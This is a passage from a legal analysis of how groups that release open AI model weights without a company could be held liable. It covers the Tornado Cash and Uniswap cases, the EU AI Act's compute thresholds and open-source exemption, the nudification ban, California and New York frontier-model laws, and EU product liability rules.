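- **Upgrades.** Prosecutors counted over 250 changes to the infrastructure during the period covered by the charges. In a letter quoted in The Block's *DOJ rejects Tornado Cash co-founder Roman Storm's latest bid to dismiss charges* (2026), they said that Storm had meanwhile told victims he had little control, and that the founders had discussed feasible safeguards and decided against them.
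- **Knowledge.** Storm kept the service going after the FBI had publicly attributed one of the largest thefts to North Korea's Lazarus Group.

Jurors do not give reasons, so no one can say which of these facts persuaded them. The law firm Venable (2025) attributes the split verdict to the different states of mind the prosecution had to prove. The money-transmitting charge required knowledge, while the laundering and sanctions charges also required intent.

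Storm has asked Failla to acquit him despite the verdict. His lawyers argue that failing to prevent a crime is different from agreeing to help with it, as the DeFi Education Fund (2026) reports. They also cite a March 2026 Supreme Court ruling that the internet provider Cox was not responsible for customers who pirated music. Prosecutors answered that Cox had an effective system for dealing with known infringers and that Storm had nothing like it.

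At a hearing in April 2026, Judge Failla asked whether merely creating Tornado Cash was a crime, and prosecutor Ben Arad said it was not. She then asked about merely maintaining it. Arad suggested that this was a crime, because clean money from honest users helps a mixer hide dirty money. DL News' *Roman Storm defends Tornado Cash operation as judge weighs acquittal* reports that she replied, "You were doing better before you started talking." She also warned listeners not to read too much into her questions.

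The parties also disagreed about whether the website was separate from the underlying software, according to the news site Atlas21. This matters to Storm because the founders could change the website but not the pools. Failla had still not ruled in late August, when she moved the retrial on the two unresolved charges to 26 April 2027, as The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports.

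### Alexey Pertsev and the missing safeguards

Alexey Pertsev, another founder, lived in the Netherlands, where a court sentenced him in May 2024 to five years and four months in prison for money laundering. The court traced $1.2 billion of the Ether in Tornado Cash to 36 thefts. Pertsev said that users were responsible for any abuse and that the technology made it impossible for him to prevent it.

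The judges did not accept that this excused Pertsev. According to the Dutch judiciary's summary, Rechtspraak's *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars*, they held the founders responsible for how the mixer worked because the founders had designed it. In their view, if Pertsev wanted to be able to act against abuse, he should have built that in. He also knew about the abuse, since he belonged to chat groups that discussed thefts and the arrival of stolen Ether in the pools. He kept developing the software until his arrest, and each step made users harder to trace.

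Willett reasoned that nobody owned the pools because they were permanent. The Dutch judges treated that permanence as a choice and held the people who made it responsible for the results. Their reasoning is more worrying for a model collective than Willett's, because publishing weights is also a decision to give up later control. But the judges also found that the mixer itself carried out the laundering and suited criminal use, which would be hard to say of a model that mostly writes emails and computer code.

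Pertsev is appealing. In the DeFi Education Fund's *Can Code Commit a Crime?* (2026), his lawyer, Judith de Boer, points out that people kept using the pools while he was in prison, and asks whether a developer must answer forever for code that cannot be changed. In *Tornado Cash* (2024), the Dutch law firm Hertoghs advocaten asks more narrowly how specific a developer's knowledge of the criminal money has to be. Knowing that thieves use mixers is much less specific than knowing about a particular deposit before it goes through. The appeal court has not announced a hearing date, but the hearing could take place in 2027.

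### Bitcoin developers and a lost fortune

The question arose in England when Tulip Trading, a company linked to the Australian computer scientist Craig Wright, sued Wladimir van der Laan and other developers of bitcoin and related networks. Tulip said that hackers had wiped the private keys to bitcoin worth about $4.5 billion from Wright's home computer, leaving it unable to move the coins. It argued that the developers owed owners a duty to use their control of the software to write a patch that would restore its access.

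Most of the developers lived abroad, so Tulip had to show that there was a serious issue to be tried before an English court would hear the case. A High Court judge thought there was none, but the Court of Appeal disagreed in *Tulip Trading v. van der Laan* (2023). Lord Justice Birss reasoned that a small, identifiable group arguably controlled the official code and could accept or reject changes to it. Its members therefore made decisions for owners about property the owners had in effect entrusted to them. On those facts, they might be fiduciaries, who must put someone else's interests ahead of their own, and their duty might include fixing faults as well as not causing harm.

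The developers called themselves a shifting group of volunteers and said that network participants could refuse to run a patch they disliked. Birss thought only a trial could establish whether control was as dispersed as they claimed. He acknowledged that Tulip would need a significant extension of the law to win.

The trial never took place. In March 2024 another judge announced that Wright was not bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, despite his claim to be, and Tulip then dropped its case. In a written judgment that May, the judge found that Wright had forged documents on a large scale. The appeal decision shows only that the argument deserved a trial. The argument also fits AI models poorly, because someone who downloads weights leaves no property in the maintainers' hands.

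### Scam tokens on Uniswap

Uniswap is software for trading cryptocurrency directly between users, and anyone can create a token and offer it there. Nessa Risley and other investors bought tokens that turned out to be scams. They could not identify the sellers, so they sued the company that developed Uniswap, its chief executive, a related foundation and three investment firms.

Failla, who later presided over Storm's trial, dismissed *Risley v. Uniswap* in August 2023. Every trade ran through Uniswap's general contracts, but the fraud was in the tokens, which strangers had written. She compared the claim to suing the developer of a self-driving car because somebody used the car to rob a bank. The investors had been harmed but could not identify the wrongdoers, and she thought it was up to Congress to fill that gap. In February 2025 an appeals court upheld the dismissal of the federal securities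 claims but told her to reconsider the state-law claims.

Uniswap's developers had much in common with Storm, including a website and ways to profit from the project, but the legal questions were different. Risley had to show that the developers sold the tokens or were parties to unlawful contracts, while the prosecution had to show that Storm joined in running a business that he knew was moving stolen money. General awareness that some users were dishonest was not enough to make Uniswap liable.

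### What the Justice Department and Congress have said

In April 2025 Todd Blanche, then deputy attorney general, told prosecutors to end "regulation by prosecution" of the cryptocurrency industry, in a memo that the law firm Foley & Lardner discusses. Two weeks after Storm's conviction that August, Matthew Galeotti, the acting head of the Justice Department's criminal division, said that "writing code" is not a crime, though the department would still prosecute people who knowingly commit crimes or help others commit them. He added that it would not approve new charges like the one against Storm if the software was truly decentralized, only automated transactions between users, and gave no third party custody and control of users' assets.

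This is a policy statement that a later administration can withdraw, and it is narrower than its reception suggested. Seven months later, prosecutors asked to retry Storm on the laundering and sanctions charges. The founders of Samourai Wallet, a mixer that relied on a server they ran, pleaded guilty and were sentenced to five and four years in prison.

Developers have had trouble getting a clearer answer before releasing their software. Michael Lewellen wrote a crowdfunding tool that never held users' money, but he did not release it because he feared prosecution. He asked a federal court to rule on whether he could legally release it, and the court dismissed his case (Baker McKenzie, 2026).

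Congress could settle the question for cryptocurrency. Under the Clarity Act, which the House of Representatives passed by 294 votes to 134 in July 2025, developers who cannot move users' funds would not count as money transmitters. Republicans revised the bill's sections on decentralized finance shortly before the Senate voted on whether to take it up, a step that required 60 votes (Crypto in America, *New Clarity Act text lands before key Senate vote*, 2026). The attempt failed on 15 September 2026 (CBS News, *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill*, 2026). The bill was still pending on 22 October, when EconoTimes described a 49–50 vote against taking it up (*Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules*, 2026). Members of both parties introduced a separate bill in February 2026 to protect developers from criminal prosecution.

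### Three questions for a released model

No court has applied these cases to an AI model. The facts that judges and prosecutors kept returning to nevertheless suggest what to ask a maintainer who claims to have lost control:

1. What could this person still change after the release?
2. Did they earn money from people's use of the model?
3. Did they know about the harmful use while they could still do something about it?

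The answers depend heavily on whether the maintainer runs an endpoint, a web address where customers send questions to a model hosted on the maintainer's own machines.

| | Runs a paid endpoint | Only uploaded the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Power to change | can filter requests, suspend a customer, replace the model or switch it off | can edit the download page, delete the hosted file and publish a new version, but cannot alter existing copies |
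| Earnings | a fee for each request | usually none from use |
| Knowledge | complaints, payment records and, if kept, logs of requests | only what other people report |

Suppose the health app in the liver case paid a maintainer $400 a month for an endpoint, and a pharmacist wrote to warn the maintainer that the app was recommending dangerous doses. The maintainer could suspend the app's account that afternoon. If the maintainer kept taking the money and the claimant overdosed three weeks later, the defence of lost control would be false. Her negligence claim would also be much easier to prove, because suspending the account would have prevented the answer that injured her.

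Suppose instead that the maintainer had only uploaded the weights and the app company ran its own copy. The maintainer would have learned the same thing from the pharmacist's message but could have done very little about it. Deleting the uploaded file would not have changed the app's advice. Posting a warning would have taken minutes, but the claimant would again have to show that the app company would have read it in time.

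That maintainer's position gets worse if they publish version 1.1 with the same fault after the warning, because they have then made a new decision knowing the danger. This is the closest parallel to Storm's 250 changes and to Pertsev's continued work on the mixer. People who publish nothing can also have control. If Sam Dare is right that one co-founder effectively controls Bittensor's upgrades, that co-founder could hardly call the network uncontrollable.

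Earning fees seems to matter less by itself. Chainalysis, a firm that helped the government trace money through Tornado Cash, earned fees as a relayer in 2022, and prosecutors did not charge it. Fees are stronger evidence when the maintainer also has the power to refuse a customer, because they give the maintainer a reason to ignore misuse.

Relying on the first question alone would create a bad incentive. A maintainer who keeps the ability to suspend abusive users would face more liability than one who deliberately gives up every means of intervening, so a cautious lawyer might advise a collective to keep no safeguards. The Dutch court avoided this by considering choices made at the design stage, but its approach could expose almost anyone who publishes weights to liability. Negligence law offers a more moderate way to do the same thing, because courts can examine what the maintainers did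 before they published, when they still had complete control.

### Why the comparison with mixers is imperfect

All of these disputes were about money or digital assets, and most depended on statutes that will seldom apply to a model. Van Loon won because of the word "property" in a sanctions law, the Uniswap investors lost because of how securities law defines the people they could sue, and the jury convicted Storm under a statute on transmitting money. The claimant with the damaged liver does not need to satisfy any of those definitions. The Clarity Act's protection for developers would not help a maintainer she sued either, because she would not be accusing anyone of running an unlicensed payment business.

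Prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, whereas a civil plaintiff has to show only that her version of events is more likely true than not. A maintainer could therefore lose a civil suit even if Failla acquits Storm on every count.

Unlike a model, a mixer also needs many users to work well. If only one person uses it, anyone can trace the money, and every honest user who joins makes thieves harder to find. Arad's argument that merely maintaining Tornado Cash was a crime relied on this effect. A copy of a language model works just as well for a criminal who is its only user, so a maintainer who keeps a download page running for researchers does not make the criminal's copy more effective.

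## Which AI laws bind a group without a company

Apart from the risk of lawsuits and prosecution, a collective may have duties under the AI laws of the European Union, California and New York. Lawmakers wrote these laws mainly for companies, but some definitions are broad enough to cover a group of volunteers or a single person.

The example collective would mostly have to worry about the EU AI Act, which has separate rules for models and systems. A model is the trained file, while a system is something people can use directly, such as a chatbot or an app with a model inside it. A collective that only publishes weights supplies a model. If it also runs a public chat page, it supplies a system as well.

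### The compute thresholds

The Act's duties for model developers apply to "general-purpose" models, which can do a wide range of tasks well. The Act sets no precise test for this, so the European Commission, which enforces these duties through its AI Office, suggested one in July 2025. Under its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model probably qualifies if training it took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

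The example collective's model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, a rule that also appears in the guidelines, its training took 6.3 × 10²³ operations. That is about six times the Commission's threshold, so the model almost certainly counts as general-purpose. So do Covenant-72B, at about 4.8 × 10²³, and Psyche's Consilience, at about 2.9 × 10²³. INTELLECT-1, at about 6 × 10²², and Pluralis-8B, at about 2.6 × 10²², are below the threshold. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) notes that the Commission's draft had set the threshold at 10²², which both models would have exceeded.

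The computing figure is only an indicator of whether a model is general-purpose. An unusually versatile small model is general-purpose, but a model that can only transcribe speech is not, however much computing it took.

A provider can also estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Training the example model on Nvidia H100 chips at half their peak speed would have taken about 354,000 chip-hours. This method suits a company with one data centre, but the example collective cannot inspect the machines of its 200 pseudonymous donors. It would do better to use the numbers of parameters and tokens, which the maintainers know. The European Commission accepts an error of up to 30% but expects providers to record their assumptions.

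For a model of this size, only computing that directly contributed to the weights counts. In a run like Covenant-72B's, the submissions the validator rejected never changed the shared model, so the organizers could probably leave out the computing behind them. By the same reasoning, most of the work on Teutonic-I would not count, because about nine in ten challengers failed to replace the existing version.

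A much higher threshold applies to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training passes 10²⁵ operations. The example model would reach it at

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 70 × 10⁹) ≈ 24 trillion tokens,

or sixteen times as much text as it used. Its provider would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model would cross the threshold. The provider would also have to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft, which makes little sense for weights that anyone can download. The Commission can impose the same duties on a smaller model by designating it.

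No known decentralized run has come near 10²⁵ operations, but one could soon. At the twentyfold annual growth that Epoch AI found, a run one year after Covenant-72B would use about 9.6 × 10²⁴, close to the threshold.

### Who counts as the provider

The duties fall on the provider, which the Act defines as "a natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body" that develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A natural person is a human being, so an individual without a company can still be a provider. Few individuals will train a general-purpose model alone, though, because 10²³ operations cost about $112,000 if an H100 rents for $2 an hour.

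The Act does not define "other body". EU data protection law uses the same words for who is responsible for personal data, and the Court of Justice considered them in a 2025 case about an Austrian government office that had sent letters about Covid vaccination. The court accepted that national law could make the office responsible even though it had no legal personality, as long as it could carry out the duties in practice. A collective could therefore be a provider without registering as a legal entity, although an office with staff and a budget is a much easier case than a group on a Discord server.

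The European Commission gives an example that fits model collectives fairly well. If individuals or organizations develop a model for a collaboration that then releases it, the provider is usually the coordinator but may be the collaboration itself, depending on the facts. Whoever develops a model and uploads it to someone else's repository remains the provider, so a collective can't pass its duties to Hugging Face by uploading its model there.

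Hugging Face might be a provider for a different reason. It coordinated BigScience, which trained BLOOM on about 366 billion tokens, using roughly 3.9 × 10²³ operations. On the Commission's usual reading, that role would make Hugging Face the provider of BLOOM. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. They need not retrain those models or reconstruct training records that no longer exist, if they explain the gaps.

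### A group with no coordinator

The example collective has no leader, and its five maintainers all hold release keys. The model page carries the collective's name, and no outside party had the model developed for it. Since there is no obvious coordinator, the collective would probably be the provider, but the Commission would still need a person to answer its letters.

The Commission could also treat one maintainer as the coordinator if that person recruited the donors, set the training schedule and announced the release, even if members described themselves as equals in the group's chat. The 40 contributors and 200 donors face much less risk because they did not put anything on the market under their own names.

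Treating all five maintainers as joint providers would be harder. Data protection law recognizes joint controllers, who must agree on who handles each duty, but the AI Act has no equivalent for people who release a model together. A collective can avoid the argument over who counts as the provider by naming one person or organization as coordinator before training starts and giving them the authority and money to do the paperwork.

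Teutonic-I, which has anonymous miners and four named authors, is a harder case. The miners competed to have their work accepted but did not decide to release anything. Whoever set the rules of the contest arguably had the model developed, and the four authors would be natural people to ask. If several people set the rules and someone else owns the account that published the model, the Commission would have to choose between the organizers and the publisher.

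The untrained starting file for Teutonic-II raises no such problem yet, because it cannot perform any task.

### Giving the model away

A volunteer group may do better to argue that its activity is not commercial than that it has no coordinator. Under the AI Act, putting a model on the market means supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", which can include supplying it for free. The Commission's Blue Guide to EU product law says that occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists should not normally count as commercial. Volunteers who gave away one model and sold nothing could argue that the Act does not apply to them.

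A footnote in the 2025 guidelines gives this argument some support. The European Commission wrote that it had raised the threshold from its draft because non-commercial groups had trained several of the smaller models in its earlier sample purely for research, and it considered those models unrepresentative of the ones the Act should cover. But the Commission also lists uploading a model to a public repository as a way to put it on the market, with no exception for volunteers.

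No court has decided when a collective's activity counts as commercial. A collective that charges for access or regularly releases models for businesses to use looks commercial even if it makes no profit. If the example collective gave everything away, its status would be uncertain, and meeting the duties that apply to open models would probably cost less than litigating.

Some developers might prefer to keep out of Europe. If a developer clearly excludes the EU, and a company elsewhere builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, that company becomes the model's provider instead of the developer. Excluding the EU works less well when the model is on an ordinary download page that Europeans can open. A licence that forbids use in Europe would also disqualify the model from the Act's open-source exemption.

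### What the open-source exemption removes

The exemption has three conditions. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. Nobody may monetize access to it. The weights must be public, together with information about the model's architecture and how to use it. A European Commission guide to the rules sets out the effect on each duty:

| Duty | Ordinary provider | Provider of an exempt open model |
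|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | yes | no |
| Give documentation to businesses that build on the model | yes | no |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | yes | no |
| Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law | yes | yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | yes | yes |

Research-only licences and licences that require large users to pay do not meet the first condition. A licence can restrict uses that pose a significant risk to safety or fundamental rights, if the restrictions are proportionate and do not single out particular groups.

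Under the third condition, the published information must cover the model's capabilities and limitations, so uploading a file is not enough. If the maintainers knew from a test that their model recommended dangerous doses of medicine and left this out, the Commission could question whether they had met the condition. Because of the omission, they would lose the exemption and the injured claimant would have evidence of carelessness.

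Dropping the requirement for a representative saves a volunteer group money but is awkward for the regulator. A California company that sells access to a closed model must give the AI Office a contact in Europe, while the pseudonymous maintainers of an open model, who are much harder to find, do not have to.

The two remaining duties are manageable if someone plans for them. The copyright policy must include a way to identify and respect publishers' opt-outs from data mining. A collective that keeps a list of its datasets can fill in the Commission's published template for the training summary, but the organizers of a contest like Teutonic-I may not know what text the winning miners used. They would have to require every miner to name their data with each submission, because nobody can work it out from the weights later.

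### Whether token rewards are monetization

The guidelines do not mention tokens, so their effect on the exemption depends on the general test, which is whether anyone has to pay for access to the model or for using, changing or sharing it. Several common arrangements fail:

- charging commercial users while academics use the model for free
- making people buy support before they can run it
- offering the model only on a site that charges or shows advertisements
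- collecting users' personal data for anything beyond the model's security

A network that pays people in tokens to train a model is not charging those who download it. On this reading, rewarding miners or donors is not monetization, just as paying a programmer's salary is not. If people had to spend tokens to download the model, or hold them to run it, they would be paying for access in another currency.

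Maintainers who own tokens and expect a successful model to raise the tokens' price are a borderline case, because they profit from the release although no user pays them. The European Commission says that monetization includes strategies other than charging a price, so it could count this as monetization, but all its examples involve a burden on users. The tokens are more likely to count against the maintainers on the earlier question of whether their activity is commercial, since a group that releases models to support a token's price will find it hard to argue otherwise.

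The exemption allows optional paid services, so the example collective could sell access to a hosted copy as long as the same weights remained free to download. If it offered only the hosted copy, it would lose the exemption and have to meet all five duties that apply to it.

### When someone modifies the model

Many groups fine-tune another developer's model because training their own would cost too much. Under the guidelines, they become providers only if they change the model significantly, and the indicator is whether they used more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model that is

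6.3 × 10²³ ÷ 3 = 2.1 × 10²³ operations,

or enough to train it on another 500 billion tokens. A hobbyist who fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens uses about one five-thousandth of that.

If the hobbyist does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold drops to a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² operations. The collective can therefore help people who build on its work by publishing its compute estimate. Even a modifier who crosses the threshold only has to document the changes and the new data.

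Computing power is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is. The seller of WormGPT almost certainly used a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train GPT-J. A small fine-tune can remove a model's safeguards, and under this rule the person who did it would have none of a model provider's duties. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet its criterion, and it may change the criterion.

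### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order its provider to restrict or recall it, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. A week later, the Commission confirmed that more than 30 providers had received them (TIC's en la Web, *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act a más de 30*, 2026). Some questions concerned the safety of the most advanced models, and others, about copyright, went particularly to providers that had stayed out of voluntary talks or had not published a training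 summary.

Neither account names a volunteer project among the recipients or mentions a fine. But an open project is likely to fail to provide a training summary, and the exemption does not remove the duty to publish one. Anyone can check for the summary on the model's download page.

In September, when a journalist asked about recent incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). OpenAI could comply by switching off a model on its own servers, but the example collective could not retrieve copies that people had already downloaded.

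The regulator may first hear about a collective from a business that uses its model or from one of its contributors. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) is open to businesses that build systems on a model, so the health app company could have reported the maintainers for a missing summary. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a separate channel for whistleblowers who work with a provider, which a contributor could use if they knew the published summary was false. The patient with the damaged liver would get no money through either channel, because the fines do not go to victims. She would still have to bring a claim for negligence or under the EU's product liability rules.

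### Collecting a fine from a group without legal personality

An "other body" can have duties under the AI Act, but it is not obvious how such a body would pay a fine. EU competition law applies to any economic unit regardless of its legal form, but the EU courts still require the Commission to address a fining decision to a legal person who can be made to pay. A court would probably expect something similar under the Act.

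National courts and bailiffs then do the collecting, under their own rules. Suppose the Commission fined the example collective €50,000 because it had published no training summary. There are three ways it might try to get the money:

1. It could name a coordinator as the provider. If that person lived in Lyon, French bailiffs could seize money from their bank account, and the coordinator would have to ask the other maintainers for a contribution.
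2. It could name the collective. This is most likely to work in a country such as Germany, where creditors can enforce a judgment against an unregistered association's own property, in this case the treasury.
3. It could argue that the maintainers are partners under national law and owe the partnership's debts.

The second route still requires three signatures to move the treasury's tokens. If all five maintainers live outside the EU, the first and third are weak too, because courts seldom enforce a foreign government's penalties. A decision against the collective might still lead a hosting site or a European customer to stop dealing with it.

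The Act caps fines at €15 million or three per cent of turnover, whichever is higher, so a volunteer group with no turnover faces a maximum of €15 million, many times the example treasury. However, the Act requires fines to be proportionate, and the European Commission may reduce them for providers that follow its code of practice. Providers that don't sign the code have to explain how they comply in some other way and can expect more questions.

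### The ban on nudification systems

A newer part of the Act is more likely to apply to an individual. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added two prohibitions that have applied since 2 December 2026. They cover systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

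Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, sets out when the ban applies to someone who supplies a system. Producing such material may be the system's purpose. Otherwise, two things must both be true:

- The material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that does not require significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that people report.

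Systems that fail this test would not be hard to find. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a European watchdog's finding that seven of nine leading image tools on the site would undress a woman in response to a plain request. Only 3% had any moderation.

The Act generally exempts free and open-source systems, but not prohibited ones (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The ban applies to systems, however, and a weights file is only a model. The Swedish commentator Alexandersson, in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa* (2026), thinks the ban could apply to someone who adapts a general model and supplies a finished tool for undressing people, but finds it less clear whether the ban covers distributing the weights alone.

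Many hobbyists work in this gap, publishing small add-on files, called LoRAs, that teach an existing image model a new subject or style. A LoRA for undressing people in photographs is useless without the base model and software to run it, so its author could argue that it is not a system. But the author's intention would be plain, and a regulator could answer that the file and ordinary free software together make a working tool. The author would have little basis for the argument if they also put up a web page where visitors could upload a photograph.

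General image models are a harder case for a well-meaning collective. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* lists safeguards mentioned in the law's recitals, including filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, and checking requests and results. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that recitals are not binding by themselves but guide courts and authorities. Data filtering and refusal training affect the weights, so every downloaded copy includes their effects. Checks on requests and results run in separate software, which a downloader can leave out. A collective that releases image weights should therefore rely on the first two safeguards, although later fine-tuning may undo them.

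The ban also covers people who use a system to make such material. Alexandersson writes that this is now illegal even for private individuals. That may overstate the ban, because the Act's duties for users do not apply to people who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional activity, though national criminal law may still punish them. The exclusion protects only users, so someone who publishes a tool for others cannot rely on it.

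According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, victims can complain to the authorities or go directly to court. National authorities will handle most cases where one person has built a system on another's model. Fines can reach €35 million or, for an undertaking, 7% of worldwide turnover. The Commission's draft guidance on the ban is open for comment until 8 January 2027 and could settle the question about weights.

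The limit on fines can be lower for a collective with sales than for a hobbyist who sells nothing. Jarovsky explains that small and medium-sized businesses face whichever limit is lower. A collective with $100,000 in annual sales could owe at most 7% of that, or $7,000, if it counts as such a business. The hobbyist may not count as a business, and would then face the €35 million limit. A regulator would not fine a hobbyist anywhere near that much, but the legislators can hardly have intended to give the seller more protection.

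### British offences for making tools

Britain has created new criminal offences of making or supplying nudification tools, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) is guidance for police on them. A prosecutor needs to decide only who made or supplied the tool, not whether a collective is a provider or an association.

The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced by the government in 2025, also included an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool for generating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Its wording covered both programs and electronic information made or adapted for that purpose. A LoRA trained to produce such images could therefore qualify even without accompanying software, but a general image model would not qualify merely because criminals misuse it.

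Rules of this kind suit loosely organized groups better than the EU's fines do, because they apply to the person who made the harmful file and not to donors or translators on the same project. They still depend on police identifying that person.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same threshold and is due to take effect in January 2027.

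| Law | Threshold in operations | Size of the example model | Who can face a fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose | 10²³ | 6 times the threshold | any provider |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | a sixteenth | any provider |
| SB 53 | 10²⁶ | about 1/160 | developers with revenue above $500 million |
| RAISE Act, as amended | 10²⁶ | about 1/160 | developers with revenue above $500 million |

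The example collective would have to train its model on about 238 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold. The computing would cost about $112 million at the rental price used earlier.

Under SB 53, a "frontier developer" is a person who has trained, or started to train, a model of that size. This definition can cover the organizer of a decentralized run, who starts the training even if strangers do all the computing. Every frontier developer has to publish a report when it releases a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates, must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Only these large developers face the law's penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so a volunteer group could break the law without facing a fine under it.

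The 2024 bill that California's governor vetoed defined "person" to include any group of people acting in concert, which would have settled whether an unregistered collective could be a developer. SB 53 does not appear to repeat this definition, so a court would probably turn to the state's general rules, which treat associations and partnerships as persons. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 did include groups acting in concert. It also excluded accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they did academic research, but this would not help volunteers who merely described their work as research. SB 53 relies on its size thresholds rather than an academic exclusion.

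New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to SB 53. The original bill defined large developers by their spending on computing, with a threshold of $100 million. The agreed amendments instead use a threshold of $500 million in revenue. A collective that attracted $112 million worth of donated computing might have met the spending test, but it would never meet the revenue test if it earned nothing.

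### Federal efforts to override state laws

The federal government may prevent the states from enforcing even these limited rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asking for legislation to replace them with a national standard. The order cannot override a state law without an act of Congress or a successful court challenge.

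Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September 2026 to create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. The bill would allow civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. If the bill applied to the example collective, the maximum penalty for one violation on one day would exceed the collective's whole treasury.

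An injured person has less at stake in this dispute than a regulator does. Partnership and negligence law apply to everyone, so a federal statute that replaced only state rules written for AI would not affect her lawsuit. A broader statute could also give developers immunity from ordinary claims, and she would then have to find a defendant it did not protect.

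## EU product and cybersecurity law for volunteers and stewards

The woman with the damaged liver would have an easier case in the European Union if she could sue over a defective product, because she would not have to prove that anyone was careless. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, requires manufacturers to pay for injuries that their defective products cause. It expressly treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. A second law, the Cyber Resilience Act, requires manufacturers to keep software and connected devices secure.

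Both laws are meant to spare volunteers who give software away. They do this by separating commercial supply from everything else, which works fairly well for a small program but less well for a model.

### Liability without fault

A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect. The claimant must prove the defect, her injury and the link between them. But a court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to hand over relevant evidence, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect or a causal link once she shows that it is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

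The EU directive removes some familiar defences. An "as is" clause has no effect against an injured person, and a manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes by blaming a third party. According to the directive's recitals, a warning is not enough to make an otherwise defective product safe, so a notice against medical use would help a defendant less than it would in a negligence case.

Under the directive, individuals can claim compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, and negligence law usually doesn't either, so the user of the bookkeeping app would get nothing.

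A bare file of weights may not be a product. The recitals list AI systems among the software the directive covers, but they exclude information, including "the mere source code of software". Weights do nothing until another program runs them, so a publisher could argue that they are information, like an e-book. This argument matters only when someone supplies the weights alone, because an app that contains the model is plainly software and the weights are one of its components.

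A directive takes effect through national legislation. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in June, six months before the deadline, that about a third of the 27 member states had published draft bills. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* found that many were making no progress. If a country misses the deadline, a claimant there generally cannot enforce the directive against a private defendant. Judges must interpret existing national law consistently with the directive as far as possible, and the claimant may be able to sue the state for the delay. Otherwise, she would have to rely on legislation based on the previous directive, from 1985, which left it unclear whether software was a product.

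### Where commercial supply begins

The Product Liability Directive does not apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. Under the recitals, contributing to such software or putting it in an open repository is not commercial in itself, and the exemption normally covers non-profit organizations too. Supply becomes commercial when the supplier charges money for the software, or provides it in exchange for personal data that the supplier uses for anything except improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

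The rule on personal data could make a collective's activity commercial even if it earns no money. Suppose the maintainers run a free chat page and train the next version of the model on what people type there, including personal details. Improving the model's answers is not one of the three permitted purposes, so the maintainers may be supplying the chat page commercially. Requiring an email address before a download could have the same effect if the collective uses the addresses for publicity.

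Similarly, under the recitals of the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), whether software is commercial depends on how it is supplied, not on how its development was financed, so token rewards for training would not by themselves make a free model commercial. The European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), a draft from March, adds that a donation link does not normally make software commercial, even if donations exceed the project's costs. It does if only donors get the current release or its security fixes.

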